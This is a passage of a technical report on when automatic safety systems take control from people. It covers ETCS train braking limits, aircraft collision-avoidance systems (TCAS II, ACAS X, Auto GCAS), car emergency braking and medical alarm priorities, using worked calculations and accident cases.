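When the computer commands the brakes, the reaction time is close to zero, but ETCS still makes pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that a train that is speeding up will keep accelerating while the braking force builds up, and that the train is going slightly faster than its instruments show.

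### Five limits

The emergency-brake intervention limit is the place where the emergency brake must come on. It is the last effective moment, expressed as a location. Four other limits come before it.

In this example, a train runs at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) on level track, with a guaranteed deceleration of 0.7 m/s² and an emergency brake that builds up in 3.5 s. It travels 156 m while the brake builds up and another 1,411 m while braking, so the last limit lies about 1,570 m before the stopping point. The service brake, which drivers use for ordinary stops, is assumed to build up in 3 s. ETCS gives the driver a fixed 9 s between the first two limits and 4 s between the permitted-speed limit and the first automatic braking, with the warning 2 s before that braking. The table ignores error in the measured speed.

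| Limit | Time before the last effective moment | Distance to the stopping point | What ETCS does | What the driver can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 16 s | 2,280 m | Turns the speed display yellow and sounds once | Brake normally |
| Permitted speed | 7 s | 1,880 m | Turns the display orange and sounds an alert | Brake harder and avoid intervention |
| Warning | 5 s | 1,790 m | Sounds continuously | Brake at once and avoid intervention |
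| Service-brake intervention | 3 s | 1,700 m | Cuts power and applies the full service brake | Add braking, but not reduce it |
| Emergency-brake intervention | 0 s | 1,570 m | Applies the emergency brake | Wait for the release conditions |

At the last limit, which is the last moment when braking is effective, the train is 35 s from the stopping point at its present speed and will take 67 s to stop. A driver who first notices the need to brake at the indication is 51 s from the stopping point and has 16 s before the last limit. The United Nations rule for cars requires a warning of only 0.8 s.

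The computer recalculates the limits for the train's current speed, so they move closer to the stopping point as the driver slows down. A driver who brakes early enough never reaches the later limits. The driver cannot veto the intervention and can prevent it only by braking first. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, ETCS therefore moves from about level 4, where it advises, to level 7, where it acts and informs.

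The service-brake step is optional. ERA explains that designers include it because frequent emergency braking can damage trains and track. The settings that DB InfraGO, Germany's main track operator, gives in *ETCS Nationale Werte* do not allow automatic service braking on the approach to a target. With those settings, the example has no fourth step, and the first indication comes 13 s before the last effective moment instead of 16 s.

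When ETCS releases the brakes depends on why it applied them. After overspeeding, it releases the service brake once the train is back within the permitted speed. Each country chooses whether the emergency brake is also released at that point or only at a standstill, and DB InfraGO has chosen the earlier release. If a train passes the end of its movement authority, the emergency brake stays on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the event, according to ERA's *Other procedures (OTH)*, part of its handbook for drivers. After a loss of radio contact, ETCS releases the brake once the train has stopped or received a new valid message.

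This sequence works only if the stopping point stays fixed. If a signaller suddenly withdraws part of a movement authority, the train may already be past the new emergency limit, leaving the driver no useful warning. Europe's Rail's *T62 Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by Signaller action* (2026), a requirement for future signalling systems, calls for commands that revoke an authority with as little forced emergency braking as possible.

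### Weak brakes, wet rails and line capacity

The guaranteed deceleration is much lower than the train normally achieves. For trains whose brakes engineers have measured in advance, ETCS computes it as:

guaranteed deceleration = nominal deceleration × K_dry × [K_wet + w × (1 − K_wet)]

K_dry allows for worn or failed brake parts. The track operator chooses the confidence level, and in ERA's example of a 160 km/h train, the chance of braking worse than assumed on dry rails is 1 in 100 million. K_wet is the loss of braking on a standard slippery rail, which engineers measure in tests. The track operator also sets w, which scales the wet-rail reduction from full at 0 to none at 1.

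A nominal deceleration of 1.1 m/s², with K_dry at 0.72, K_wet at 0.9 and w at 0, gives 0.71 m/s², about the figure in the example. Without the margins, the train would brake to a stop in 898 m instead of 1,411 m. The extra 513 m lengthens the gap needed between trains, because a driver can keep running at full speed only outside the indication limit for the section that the train ahead still occupies. At 160 km/h, a train covers 513 m in 11.5 s. If trains could otherwise follow each other every 108 s, the margins would cut the line's capacity from 33 trains an hour to 30.

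In ERA's example, the train travels 2,107 m from indication to standstill, of which the nominal braking distance is only 760 m. Part of the difference allows for uncertainty about the brakes. If staff describe the same three-coach train by a single brake percentage, and the computer estimates its braking from that, the distance grows to 2,464 m. In the talk *ETCS Braking curves* (2024), the Czech signalling supplier AŽD argues that ETCS could drop two of its assumptions, a constant rate of speeding up and a constant build-up time. Saoulidis (2025), in a Delft thesis on Dutch drivers, cites research showing that drivers also waste track space by deviating from the recommended speed curve.

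The end of a movement authority is certain from the start, so the main drawback of a larger margin is lost line capacity, rather than more false activations as in cars.

### Positive Train Control

The United States has a counterpart called Positive Train Control (PTC). Congress required it in 2008, after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law leaves the design open but requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excess speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. By the end of 2020, railroads had it working on all of the roughly 57,500 route miles where the law required it.

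The version of PTC that most freight railroads use locates the train by satellite, compares its position with a stored track map and predicts its braking distance. It warns the engineer (driver), then applies the brakes if the engineer does not slow down. Like ETCS, it follows fixed rules. The main difference is that PTC usually supplements existing signals or dispatchers' instructions, which crews still follow, whereas ETCS can replace lineside signals with a screen in the cab. American freight trains are often more than a mile long and vary greatly in weight, which makes their stopping distance harder to predict.

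### Why trains are the easiest case

A train cannot steer, so only its speed can be controlled, and the physics of stopping it is well understood. The computer gets the location of clear track ahead from the signalling system and assumes it is correct, so it does not need to recognise hazards in camera images.

*Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System* (2026) notes that ETCS can apply the brakes but cannot apply power, which the driver or an automatic driving system controls.

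Most importantly, a train has a safe state, which is to be stopped. The signalling keeps other trains away from a stopped train, so a false alarm normally does little harm. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, braking is worthwhile once the probability of a collision reaches about 1 in 10,000. ETCS accordingly brakes even when danger is uncertain, for example when the train fails to detect an expected balise, a transponder fixed between the rails. Because trains stop so readily, an attacker who can send false stop commands can easily disrupt traffic.

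### When stopping is unsafe or protection is off

Stopping a burning train can be the worst choice. In 1972, a Japanese night express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew followed the rules and stopped inside the tunnel, and 30 people died. Japanese railways later changed the rule so that a burning train keeps going until it leaves the tunnel. ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)* lists screen symbols for areas where a train should not stop and for safe stopping places in tunnels. These symbols help the driver choose where to stop, but the handbook's conditions for releasing an ETCS brake command make no exception for tunnels. A driver can, however, override a passenger's emergency alarm.

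Equipment failures can also leave a train without a valid movement authority. Staff can then let it proceed in a mode called Staff Responsible, in which the driver has to make sure the track is clear. ETCS enforces little more than a low speed limit in this mode, which DB InfraGO mostly sets at 40 km/h. With the brakes from the example, a train at that speed stops about 127 m after the brake command, so the driver can rely on sight instead of a movement authority.

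Staff can also switch off some or all of the protection. A large metal object under the train can trigger the same alarm as a broken balise reader, and the resulting brake command could leave the train stuck. ERA describes a procedure that lets an authorised driver suppress this reaction for up to 300 m, starting from a standstill. Staff can also isolate the whole ETCS unit, which prevents it from braking the train until someone switches it back on.

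Wrong data can weaken protection without anyone switching it off. For some trains, staff type in the brake percentage that ETCS uses to calculate the braking curve. The computer flags implausible combinations of values, but the driver can override the check by holding a button for two seconds. Entering a wrong value here is the same kind of mistake that the Emirates crew made at Melbourne.

### Accidents with and without protection

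On 18 December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 mph, on the first day of passenger service over that route. It derailed from a bridge over a motorway, and three passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the engineer had lost track of the train's position on an unfamiliar line. PTC was not yet operating there, and the NTSB concluded that it would have prevented the accident.

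Protection can also fail without anyone noticing. Two months earlier, trains on the Cambrian line in Wales, which uses ETCS, had stopped receiving temporary speed limits after a signalling computer restarted. The signallers' screen still showed the limits as active. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, has since replaced the system, and tests show that the fault is gone. But ORR (2024), the British rail regulator, records that the claim that the software is reliable rests mainly on compliance with development standards, because testing cannot guarantee it completely.

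The assumption about braking was wrong in a later accident on the same line. On 21 October 2024, a train from Shrewsbury that should have waited in a passing loop overshot it by about 1,080 m and collided with an oncoming train near Talerddig, according to *Report 08/2026* (2026) by RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator. One passenger died. RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) attributes the accident to a combination of low grip, the speed of approach and a lack of sand, which trains drop on the rails to improve grip. The automatic sander failed, probably because of electrical faults, and the driver did not use the manual one. The grip was low, but not exceptionally so for that area in October.

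A train may still slide even if ETCS commands the brakes in time. If the train in the worked example achieved only half its guaranteed deceleration, it would pass the stopping point at 113 km/h and come to rest 1,411 m beyond it. Under ERA's handbook, drivers can select a slippery-rail setting in ETCS where national settings allow. ETCS then assumes weaker braking and intervenes earlier, but this depends on someone knowing about the poor grip in advance.

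Accidents in Britain can be roughly compared before and after a simpler system, the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. Britain had fitted it by the end of 2003. Between 1994 and 1999, four collisions after trains passed red signals, at Cowden, Watford, Southall and Ladbroke Grove, killed 44 people. From 2004 until the Talerddig collision, no collision of this kind killed anyone. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 14 fatal collisions. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the 1990s period includes an unusually bad run, and railways also improved driver training and signal layouts. The comparison therefore supports automatic braking but does not show how much of the improvement it caused.

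The NTSB has counted more than 150 US accidents since 1969, with over 300 deaths, that PTC could have prevented. That count is a judgement made in hindsight and assumes that PTC would have worked each time.

### Deployment and automatic driving

ETCS is spreading slowly. Saoulidis reports that it covered 10 per cent of the Dutch network in early 2025, with a full switch planned by 2050. Bahnblogstelle's *ÖBB nutzen ETCS auf Wiener Stammstrecke im Regelbetrieb* (2026) reports that part of Vienna's main suburban line has run without conventional light signals since September 2026. Passenger trains first used in-cab signalling on Britain's East Coast Main Line over the summer, between Welwyn and Hitchin, according to Network Rail's *East Coast digital milestone signals a new era* (2026). Romania began its first commercial passenger service under radio-based ETCS in November, according to the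 train maker Alstom.

Elsewhere the plans are modest or late. Germany intends to convert another 750 km by the end of 2031, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Deutsche Bahn* (2026), and Eurailpress' *ERTMS auf der Erzbahn erst 2033* reports a delay of at least four years on Sweden's iron ore line. European law adds little pressure, because the rules on EUR-Lex exempt signalling that was in service by 28 September 2023 from the current specification, except in cases such as renewal or upgrading.

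Automatic driving is being added to ETCS. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Germany's rail digitisation programme, is having Stuttgart's suburban trains fitted with both. In the form ERA's handbook covers, a machine controls power and ordinary braking while a driver stays in the cab. ERA classes these as non-safety functions, and the machine cannot command the emergency brake. ETCS applies the same limits to the machine as to a human driver and brakes the train if the machine exceeds them.

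## Collision avoidance in aircraft and cars

A stopped train is normally safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that brakes hard in traffic may be hit from behind. Collision avoidance systems in aircraft and cars therefore have no safe state to fall back on, and every needless intervention carries some risk. Designers have divided control in the last seconds between person and machine in different ways. On most airliners, a computer chooses the escape manoeuvre and the pilot flies it. On some fighters, the machine flies it once the pilot has almost run out of time. In cars, the machine brakes and the driver can cancel the braking. All of these systems act on fixed rules, although many cars use a learned model to recognise what is ahead.

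### The time test in TCAS II

TCAS II, the version of the traffic alert system that airliners carry, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio about once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. From successive replies, the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing and estimates the time to closest approach, which engineers call tau:

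tau = distance / closing speed

This works well for aircraft that meet head-on but badly for aircraft that drift together. At a closing speed of 20 knots, tau does not fall to 35 s until the aircraft are 360 m apart, and by then a slight turn could bring them together within a few seconds. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version, in which r is the distance between the aircraft and D is a protected distance around them:

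modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

At cruising altitude, D is 1.1 nautical miles (2 km) for the more urgent alert. With D included, the slow encounter reaches the 35 s threshold at 1.2 nautical miles (2.2 km) instead of 360 m. In a head-on encounter at 900 knots, D increases the alert distance only from 8.75 to 8.9 nautical miles. A separate test checks whether the aircraft are, or soon will be, at nearly the same altitude. TCAS II alerts the crew only if both tests indicate a threat.

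The alert has two stages. A traffic advisory shows the pilots where the other aircraft is, so that they can look for it and prepare. A resolution advisory then tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The threshold for each advisory depends on altitude.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
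| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

Aircraft near airports fly more slowly and closer together, so the cruise thresholds would produce constant nuisance alerts there. TCAS II gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, because an escape manoeuvre could be more dangerous than the traffic.

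The computer is programmed for a pilot who starts to respond after 5 s and then settles into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. An advisory 35 s before closest approach therefore leaves 30 s to manoeuvre. In that time the aircraft climbs or descends about 710 feet, allowing for some 40 feet lost while it builds up vertical speed. Each extra second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet. With an advisory at 15 s, the aircraft moves only about 210 feet.

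If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the computer that first selects a direction transmits its choice by radio, and the other must select the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one reverses. The separation then roughly doubles if both crews follow the advisories.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations. Maintenance work had degraded the centre's conflict alert system and disabled its main telephone lines.

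The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 s before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advice, but the Tupolev's crew continued to descend. The controller, who had no display of TCAS advice, repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

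Either the controller or TCAS, acting alone, would probably have kept the aircraft apart. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The German investigators found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. A similar conflict had occurred 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS advised a climb. The violent evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

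In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop instructing that aircraft to change its path until the conflict is over. This transfers authority from the controller to TCAS at a time threshold, although the pilot still flies the aircraft. A later version of the TCAS software, 7.1, is better at detecting that one aircraft is moving the wrong way and reversing the advice to the other.

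### Automatic responses and ACAS X

Some aircraft no longer need the pilot to fly the manoeuvre. In 2009, Airbus introduced an autopilot on the A380 that follows resolution advisories. It also fits this function to the A350 and offers it on the A320 and A330 families. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. LeClair and colleagues note that European and American standards bodies have published requirements for linking autopilots to TCAS, and treat this as a precedent for linking them to ground-collision avoidance. An automatic response can save most of the 5 s that TCAS allows for the pilot to react, which can add up to 125 feet of separation.

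Engineers wrote the thresholds and rules of TCAS II by hand, whereas a computer calculated the advice of its intended successor, ACAS X, from a Markov decision process. The model covers the aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the time until they come dangerously close horizontally, and any advice already given. The penalty is very large for a collision and small for an alert, and it is larger for reversing earlier advice than for giving it in the first place.

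The calculation starts at closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works back one second at a time:

cost of an option = immediate cost + expected cost from the next second onwards

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the computer advises now, the probability of a collision is 0.001, so the expected penalty is 10 + 10 = 20. If it waits one second, there is an even chance that the other aircraft levels off and no alert is needed. Otherwise, it advises a second late, the probability of a collision is 0.002, and the expected penalty is 10 + 20 = 30. The expected penalty for waiting is half of 30, or 15, so the computer should wait. If the probability of a collision after late advice were 0.005 instead, the expected penalty for waiting would be 30, and the computer should advise now.

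The table gives a penalty for each option in each situation. In flight, the computer estimates which situations it may be in, weights the penalties by the probability of each situation and picks the option with the lowest total. Alert times therefore vary, and a predictable encounter can trigger a later alert than an erratic one with the same tau. In simulations by its developers, ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS II and also reduced the risk of collision. However, engineers cannot check the table by reading a few thresholds, so they have to test it on large numbers of simulated encounters. Any errors in the model, including in the assumed behaviour of pilots, also affect the table.

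ACAS X has several variants. One is for large drones, which can manoeuvre automatically because a remote pilot may respond late or lose the radio link. Under an FAA contract that ran from September 2024 to September 2025, Reliable Robotics assessed another variant, ACAS Xr, for use near airports.

### Recovery at the last moment

On fighters with Auto GCAS, the machine flies the escape manoeuvre. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a 2009 NASA briefing by Skoog, describes the steps. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. It then scans the stored terrain map ahead and reduces it to a single profile of the highest ground in each band of distance. When the predicted path is about to touch that profile, the autopilot takes over.

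The F-16's earlier warning systems included some that used altitude, which is a poor guide to how urgent a dive is. At constant speed v and a dive angle γ, a pull-up at n times gravity loses a height of:

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

At 250 m/s and 5 g, an aircraft loses 750 m pulling out of a 60-degree dive and 24 m pulling out of a 10-degree dive. A system set to recover at 500 m would act too late to save the first aircraft. It would act about 11 s before the second had to pull up, which most pilots would regard as a nuisance.

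The designers of the Air Force collision avoidance system measured urgency by available reaction time, the time left to decide on a recovery. To find out how late the system could act, they asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots also rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

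Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force's programme, told Air Force Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 s. The magazine describes this as time from impact, but the test programme measured time before the last possible recovery. In the 60-degree example, an aircraft 1.5 s from impact would be about 325 m up, far too low to recover. Skoog's test plan had the same minimum. The first runs left at least 4 s of reaction time, and later runs reduced this to 3, 2 and 1.5 s unless the crew reached their comfort limit sooner.

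The system acts later still, with between 0.25 and 0.8 s of reaction time left. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up about a second earlier. Waiting therefore provides evidence about the pilot's state without a sensor to monitor them. A pilot who has gone well past the limit that test pilots set for themselves has probably lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground.

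According to NLR, the test team at first let pilots override the recovery at all times because pilots insisted on final authority. The lockout in roll and yaw came only after tests showed how easily an override could spoil the recovery. The first pilot the system saved could still control pitch and pulled harder than the autopilot, reaching 7 g.

The system then returns control, but the pilot may not be ready. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, cite research estimating that total incapacitation after a high-g blackout lasts 28 s, much longer than a recovery maneuver takes. The computer keeps monitoring the flight path and can act again if the aircraft starts another dangerous descent. For civilian aircraft, LeClair and colleagues list other options, such as keeping the autopilot engaged until the pilot disconnects it.

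### Why preventing the crash ranks last

Auto GCAS has three design requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. The system therefore does nothing unless it can establish that acting would help. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, gives the example of a computer that switches itself off when it cannot verify its attitude readings, because a recovery based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

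The ranking makes sense because a safety system runs on every flight, while the emergency it guards against is rare. Suppose pilots of a certain aircraft fly into the ground once every 100,000 hours, and a system prevents 98 per cent of those crashes. If a fault in the system also flies a safe aircraft into the ground once every 50,000 hours, it causes about two crashes for each one it prevents. LeClair and colleagues measure this with a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the system is in use divided by the risk when it is not. The ratio here is about 2, and any ratio above 1 means that the system does more harm than good. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic system acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

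LeClair and colleagues propose limits for light aircraft that follow the same priorities. The system may fail to clear the terrain up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A faulty activation that creates a risk of collision must be rarer, at no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours en route. The researchers took these figures from the guidance for TCAS, which allows more risk than regulators usually do for such serious failures because TCAS saves lives overall.

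Nuisance activations matter because a pilot can switch the system off. If a system prevents 98 per cent of crashes but pilots use it on only half their flights, it prevents 49 per cent. A system that prevents 90 per cent and stays on prevents far more. According to Burns, engineers had fitted six successive warning systems to the F-16 without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Many of the warnings came too early and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or turned them off. None of the systems could help an unconscious pilot.

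Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked its recovery maneuver because it resembled what they had been trained to do. These pilots had unusual experience of the system, and some may have had a stake in its success, so the interviews are better evidence of what makes such a system acceptable than of how ordinary squadrons use it.

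A recovery has to be forceful as well as late. Altunkaya and Ozkol define a nuisance-free recovery as one that uses the maximum permitted control input and just reaches a set safety height above the terrain. A gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be planning a sharper one. Their own design shares control with the pilot instead of taking over completely. At each moment, it alters the pilot's command as little as possible while satisfying a condition of the form:

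b″ + k₁b′ + k₀b ≥ 0

Here b is the aircraft's height above the safety limit, b′ and b″ are its first and second rates of change, and k₁ and k₀ set how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit. The pilot's command passes through unchanged when the aircraft is high or climbing, and the correction grows as the aircraft sinks towards the limit. The method kept the aircraft from hitting the ground in 499 of 500 simulated dives. Pilots' acceptance of it has yet to be shown.

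### The record on fighters

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, gives the latest official total. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's count is slightly higher, at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. An earlier AFRL statement listed 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. (Some F-16s carry two people.)

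These figures are more convincing than most counts of accidents prevented. The system does not act until the pilot has less than a second to respond, so few of those pilots could have recovered unaided. But the count does not include any harm the system may have done, or show whether pilots took more risks because they had it. Lyons and colleagues raise the concern about risk-taking in discussing the converging arrows on the pilot's display, which show how close the system is to taking over. The arrows help pilots anticipate a recovery, but a pilot could also use them to fly closer to the ground.

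Ground collisions had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, but the FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no such accidents in more than eight years. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, applies the claim that the system has "essentially solved" the problem only to the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 aircraft.

The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Israel's F-16s will also receive it.

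Avoiding other aircraft is harder, because the two aircraft must coordinate their manoeuvres. AFRL developed a system that chooses among nine manoeuvres and exchanges plans with the other aircraft, and combined it with Auto GCAS. Each system must account for the other, because pulling up from the ground could cause a mid-air collision and dodging another aircraft could send the plane into a hillside. Flight tests in 2017 succeeded, but AFRL reported afterwards that the aircraft still lacked a fast, encrypted data link suitable for service.

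### Too many activations in light aircraft

A light aircraft cannot copy the fighter's manoeuvre because it has too little power to climb steeply and its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g. But it flies slowly enough to turn tightly, so civilian versions compare at least three escape paths: straight ahead, left and right. The computer can wait until only one of these remains safe.

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's version for the FAA. The system prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated dangerous situations for a Cessna 172. Many of the failures occurred at very low speed in mountainous terrain.

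To measure nuisance activations, researchers ran the software on recorded flights near Van Nuys airport in California by Cessna 172s that did not carry the system. The software would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34 per cent of 8,241 flight segments. It would have done so 6,757 times in about 3,377 hours, or twice per flight hour. LeClair and colleagues suggest a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours in cruise, and no more than one per 10 hours even in continuous low flying over mountains.

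Most of the activations were near airports. Pilots practising repeated landings or rehearsing emergency landings triggered them just short of the runway. A normal landing approach ends at the ground, so the software needs a way to recognise it. NASA's version ignored threats inside rectangles drawn around runways. In one month's data, this raised the share of flight segments without an activation from 40 to 66 per cent, but many aircraft were still outside the rectangles when the computer predicted a collision. Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of the runway, which would also remove protection from a larger area where aircraft do crash.

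The 34 per cent figure is only an estimate of what would happen in service. The recordings gave position and speed about once a second, so the team had to calculate the aircraft's bank and other movements, and left out the wind. Errors in recorded altitude caused some of the activations. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in 53 real test flights with another version of the software, but those flights totalled only 61 hours. Even with no nuisance activations, 61 hours would rule out only rates above about one every 20 hours, at 95 per cent confidence.

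### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to detect a vehicle or person ahead. It usually warns the driver first, may then brake lightly, and finally brakes hard unless the driver overrides it.

A driver can often steer around an obstacle after it has become too late to stop, which affects when the machine can act without annoying people. A car with speed v and deceleration a must start braking when the time to collision is v/2a, so the time needed grows with speed. Moving sideways by a given distance takes about the same time at any speed. For example, swerving 2 m with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 s.

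| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s before impact | 0.8 s before impact |

The last moment to brake in time and the last moment to swerve coincide at about 47 km/h. At 40 km/h, the machine can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop in time. At 100 km/h, to stop in time, it has to brake about 0.9 s before an attentive driver would need to swerve, when that driver may be about to overtake. If it waits until the last moment to swerve, it hits a stationary car at about 73 km/h.

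### Crashes prevented in the field

Jessica Cicchino of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars that had the optional equipment with cars of the same model without it, allowing for other influences on crash risk. Cars with a warning alone ran into the back of other vehicles 27 per cent less often. For cars that also had automatic braking, the reduction was 50 per cent, and 56 per cent for crashes with injuries. Inagaki and Sheridan also calculated that acting prevents more crashes than warning. Drivers who choose to pay for safety equipment may also be more careful, which could account for part of both reductions.

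The same study found that other vehicles rear-ended cars with automatic braking 20 per cent more often. Every rear-end crash has a striking and a struck vehicle, so an average car should be about equally likely to be either. For every 100 crashes of each kind, the braking system would then prevent 50 and add 20, for a net reduction of 30. The data do not show how many of the additional crashes followed false activations rather than justified hard stops.

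In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US government published a larger study, which matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles fell by only 9 per cent. In an earlier study, Cicchino found a 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes, but none on unlit roads at night.

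### Braking for no reason

In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Many drivers reported that the car had braked suddenly on a motorway while a driver-assistance system was on, so the complaints concern more than emergency braking. That month NHTSA also began investigating emergency braking in Honda Accords and CR-Vs, and in 2024 it extended that inquiry to nearly 3 million vehicles. It opened a similar inquiry into Freightliner lorries in 2023.

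Complaints cannot be used to calculate a false-activation rate, because many drivers never report an event and some may misjudge what their car reacted to. They do show that a fault can persist in cars that have passed the official tests. Those tests include a few situations in which the car must not brake hard, such as driving over a steel plate or between parked cars. A system that brakes falsely once in 50,000 km would almost certainly pass them, but in a million cars each driven 15,000 km a year, it would brake falsely 300,000 times a year.

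### American and United Nations rules

The UN regulation on automatic braking in cars requires the system to avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h on a dry road. This limit matches the range of speeds at which a machine can wait until the driver can no longer avoid a collision and still prevent it. From there up to 60 km/h, the system must slow the car by a set amount but need not prevent the collision. Carmakers may fit an off switch, but the system must turn itself back on when the driver next starts the car. The European Union has required automatic braking for vehicles ahead on all new cars since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

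The US rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is much more demanding. From September 2029, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in the dark. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

The carmakers' main trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had argued that cars would have to brake well before drivers expected, causing rear-end collisions. The figures for 100 km/h show that this is a real difficulty, since a car that must stop from that speed has to brake while the driver can still swerve. But a crash at 73 km/h is often fatal, so preventing one could justify many cases of unwanted braking, depending on how often those cause crashes.

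### What late intervention gives up

People accept late intervention because they rarely encounter it. A pilot who always pulls up with 2 s to spare will never feel Auto GCAS take over, and so has little reason to resent it or switch it off. When the system does act, it does something the pilot has failed to do, and people tolerate that better than a machine that blocks what they are trying to do.

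Acting late leaves a very small margin for error. In the 60-degree dive at 250 m/s, the aircraft loses 108 m of height during half a second of reaction time. If the terrain map is 50 m too low, nearly half of that margin is gone. Unlike an early manoeuvre, a late one leaves no time to correct a mistake or try something else, so it must work the first time, and it must be made at close to full force.

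Late intervention also leaves the person little real power to veto the machine. A pilot with less than 0.8 s to react cannot judge whether the machine is right before it acts, and can at best interrupt the recovery once it has begun. People can control the decision only earlier, when engineers set the threshold and when the pilot decides whether to leave the system on.

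## Medical alarms and devices that act on their own

Most medical monitors sound an alarm but have no authority to treat the patient, so staff decide what to do. The international standard for these alarms, IEC 60601-1-8 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2006), ranks each alarm by how bad the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon the harm would begin.

| Possible harm | Priority if onset is immediate | Priority if prompt | Priority if delayed |
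|---|---|---|---|
| Death or permanent injury | High | High | Medium |
| Injury that heals | High | Medium | Low |
| Slight injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm at all |

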